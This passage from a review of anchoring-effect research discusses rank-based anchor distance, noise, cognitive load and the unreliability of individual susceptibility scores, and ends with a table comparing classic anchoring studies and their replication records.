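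Jung and colleagues' field studies suggest that the distance between anchors matters only in some parts of the scale. In sixteen studies with 21,997 people who could pay what they wanted, the difference between two anchors' effects was predicted much better by the gap between their ranks among the amounts people pay than by the gap in dollars. If nearly everyone pays between $1 and $5, suggestions of $1 and $5 are far apart in rank, but $20 and $50 have almost the same rank because both exceed what almost everyone pays. Low suggestions also influenced payments more than high ones did, the reverse of what Jacowitz and Kahneman found for factual questions.

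Newer experiments also give weaker support than older ones to the idea that precise anchors have more influence. Earlier researchers reported that people adjust less from a figure such as $4,998 than from $5,000, perhaps because a precise number makes them think in smaller steps. Precision made little or no difference in the experiment with 1,968 people, or in the payments that Jung and colleagues studied.

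The effect of cognitive load is the best evidence for adjustment in these experiments, since a distracted person should take fewer steps away from the anchor. But Röseler, Bögler and colleagues found no effect of load in their replications, and Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time pressure. The replications were smaller, so they could have missed an effect that the larger experiment detected. Load might also strengthen anchoring by making people less sure what they think, without interrupting any steps.

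### Noise and the size of the effect

Lee and Morewedge (2022) raise this possibility in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*. By noise they mean random variation in judgement. They distinguish the anchoring effect, the shift researchers observe, from anchoring bias, the pull towards the anchor. There is no effect without the bias, but noise determines how large the effect becomes.

They increased noise by asking about larger quantities. People's uncertainty about a quantity tends to grow in proportion to its size, so someone who could mistake 20 dots for 17 or 23 could mistake 200 for 170 or 230. Suppose a traveller values one hotel room at $100, give or take $20, and another at $400, give or take $80. If low and high anchors move her answers halfway to the edges of these ranges, she will say $90 or $110 for the first room, a gap of $20, and $360 or $440 for the second, a gap of $80.

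In eleven preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, anchoring effects increased with magnitude, for the prices of hotels and doughnuts and for the number of dots in a display. *Sharp Bounds on the Variance of General Regression Adjustment in Randomized Experiments* (2024) describes one of the hotel experiments and reanalyses its data. The 400 participants saw a one-star or a five-star hotel in Miami Beach with its price, then stated the most they would pay for a two-star or a four-star hotel there. Those who had seen the five-star hotel would pay about $101 more, with a margin of error of about $22. Judging from the standard errors, this was roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, close to the average in Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis.

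A five-star hotel's price is a reasonable clue to what other hotels in the area cost, so some of this shift may have been sensible. Lee and Morewedge also compared relevant with irrelevant anchors and concluded that noise amplifies anchoring bias but does not create an anchoring effect by itself. Their account therefore explains when anchoring will be strong, but not what causes it.

The anchor's pull could come from inference. In the formula for the estate agents, a judge gives a relevant anchor more weight the less certain she is, but gives an irrelevant anchor no weight however uncertain she is. Noise would then rightly amplify the influence of a relevant anchor, whereas if the pull comes from something else, such as adjustment that stops too early, noise would amplify an error.

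On this account, if uncertainty grows in proportion to price, the shift should be the same percentage of the price for cheap and expensive goods, as it is for the two hotel rooms. Differences in the price of the goods then can't by themselves explain why willingness-to-pay experiments disagree. Yoon and colleagues' estimates imply that considering $90 instead of $10 would raise a $43 offer for a keyboard by about 42 per cent. The Amsterdam dice experiment implies that considering €9 instead of €1 would raise a €6 price for wine by about 3 per cent. Students may have been much less sure what a keyboard was worth to them than what a bottle of wine was, but nobody measured this in a way that would allow a comparison.

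### Do clever people anchor less?

Several studies have reported that intelligence or personality affects how strongly people anchor. Bergman and colleagues, for example, found a weaker effect among Swedish students with higher cognitive ability. For such claims to hold, some people must be generally more susceptible to anchoring than others. If they are, someone who stays close to the anchor when estimating a river's length should also tend to stay close to the anchor for a cat's speed.

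Researchers often score each answer by how far a person moved from the anchor towards the truth:

score = (estimate − anchor) ÷ (true value − anchor)

If a bell weighs 2,500 kilograms and the anchor is 5,000, someone who says 4,000 scores 0.4 and someone who says 3,000 scores 0.8. The second person seems less susceptible to the anchor, but may just know more about bells.

Röseler, Weber and colleagues collected 41 studies, with 9,825 people and more than 50,000 estimates. In these studies, people's scores for susceptibility to anchoring hardly agreed from one question to another. The average correlation between two questions, across four similar ways of scoring, was about 0.13. A typical study had six questions, and at that correlation an average over six has a reliability of about 0.46, where 1 means no measurement error. If the true correlation between intelligence and susceptibility were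 −0.3, researchers with a perfect intelligence test would observe only about −0.2. They would need roughly 190 people, instead of about 85, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

Some studies did produce consistent scores, but Röseler, Weber and colleagues doubt that those scores measured anchoring. If every anchor is high, a person who habitually guesses large numbers will end up close to all of them and look susceptible. The most consistent scores came from one of Lee and Morewedge's experiments, in which people priced three hotels after seeing the same anchor. Someone with a generous travel budget would probably offer a lot for all three.

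Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, designed an experiment to avoid these problems. They asked 78 people questions on varied subjects, such as the weight of polar bears and the number of crewed moon landings, and 17 of the questions were usable. Each person saw both high anchors (1.8 times the true value) and low anchors (the true value divided by 1.8). The researchers explained anchoring beforehand and asked participants to resist it.

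The anchors still had a significant effect on 14 of the 17 questions, with effects ranging from 0.60 to 1.67 standard deviations. With 17 questions and an average correlation of 0.13, reliability should have been about 0.7. Instead it was 0.15 for one scoring method and zero for the other three. The sample was small, but this is a poor result for an experiment designed to measure susceptibility well.

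Anchoring can have a large average effect even when scores of individual susceptibility are unreliable. If an anchor raised everyone's estimate by the same amount, the effect would be easy to find, but people would not differ in susceptibility. Susceptibility might also vary from moment to moment, or differences in what people know about each subject might hide it. Weber and Röseler found little sign that people who said they had only guessed stayed closer to the anchor than people with some idea of the answer, but some of these groups were very small.

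Unreliable scores make real relationships harder to find, so they don't prove that Bergman and colleagues were wrong, but they do make a significant correlation in a small study more likely to be a fluke or an exaggeration. Röseler, Weber and colleagues report that when researchers pool the studies, anchoring has an average relationship of about zero with cognitive ability, self-control and the main personality traits. That doesn't establish that clever people anchor as much as others, because the pooled studies used the same poor measurements.

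There is better evidence that knowledge of the subject protects against anchoring. It was associated with weaker anchoring in Jacowitz and Kahneman's study and in the experiment with 1,968 people. A clever person may anchor less on the questions she happens to know about, and an estate agent may resist an anchor about houses but follow one about rivers.

### The cases side by side

The cases differ in several ways at once, so comparing them has the same weakness as comparing published studies. Their effects are also measured on different scales, so an anchoring index can't be compared directly with a standardised effect size (d).

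The Nairobi experiment is the most useful for separating the possible causes, because it combined random anchors with high stakes and still produced an index of about 0.5. A random source and real money are therefore not enough to eliminate anchoring, even together. The near-zero results at UCLA and in Amsterdam are probably due partly to what people were judging. Most students have bought chocolates or wine before, but few know even roughly how long light takes to reach Jupiter.

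Replications have mostly succeeded when people considered a number as a possible answer to a factual question. They have succeeded much less often when the number was merely present, or when the experiment was meant to show how anchoring works.

| Case | Judgement | Visibly random anchor? | Money at stake? | Size of effect | Replication record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheel of fortune | UN membership | Yes | In one version | Index 0.36 | Random anchors still work, but usually less well than unexplained ones |
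| Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions | Facts | No | None reported | Index just under 0.5 | Four questions repeated in 36 samples, with large effects on all four |
| Self-generated anchors | Facts | No | In some studies | People moved about 81% of the way to the truth | Warnings, load and need for cognition made no difference in later studies |
| Brandenburg Gate | Height | Described as random | No | Index 0.42 | Larger study supports the role of the dimension; test for activated knowledge failed |
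| Elephant, then giraffe | Weight | No | No | d about 0.33 | Similar design repeated with 388 people, d about 0.25 |
| Incidental numbers | Various | Merely present | No | d 0.04 in Many Labs | Earlier, larger effects did not replicate |
| Flashed numbers | Prices and risks | Hidden | No | d 0.69 and 0.87 in the original studies | Both failed |
| Estate agents | House value | No | No | Index 0.41 | Later estimates vary widely |
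| Lawyers with dice | Sentence | Yes | No | d 0.80 | Similar result from the same team |
| Six products at MIT | Willingness to pay | Yes | Yes | Correlations 0.32 to 0.52 | Succeeded in Sweden and with cards; little or no effect at UCLA or with dice |
| Unpleasant sounds | Willingness to accept | In one experiment | Yes | d 0.94 in Experiment 2 | Repeated once, d 0.26, too imprecise to settle the matter |
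| Waiting for the bus | Departure time | No | Yes, up to a cent per answer | Index about 0.1 | One experiment with supplied anchors, 43 people |
| Students in Nairobi | Facts | Yes | Yes, up to about $130 | Index about 0.5 | One study, about 600 people |
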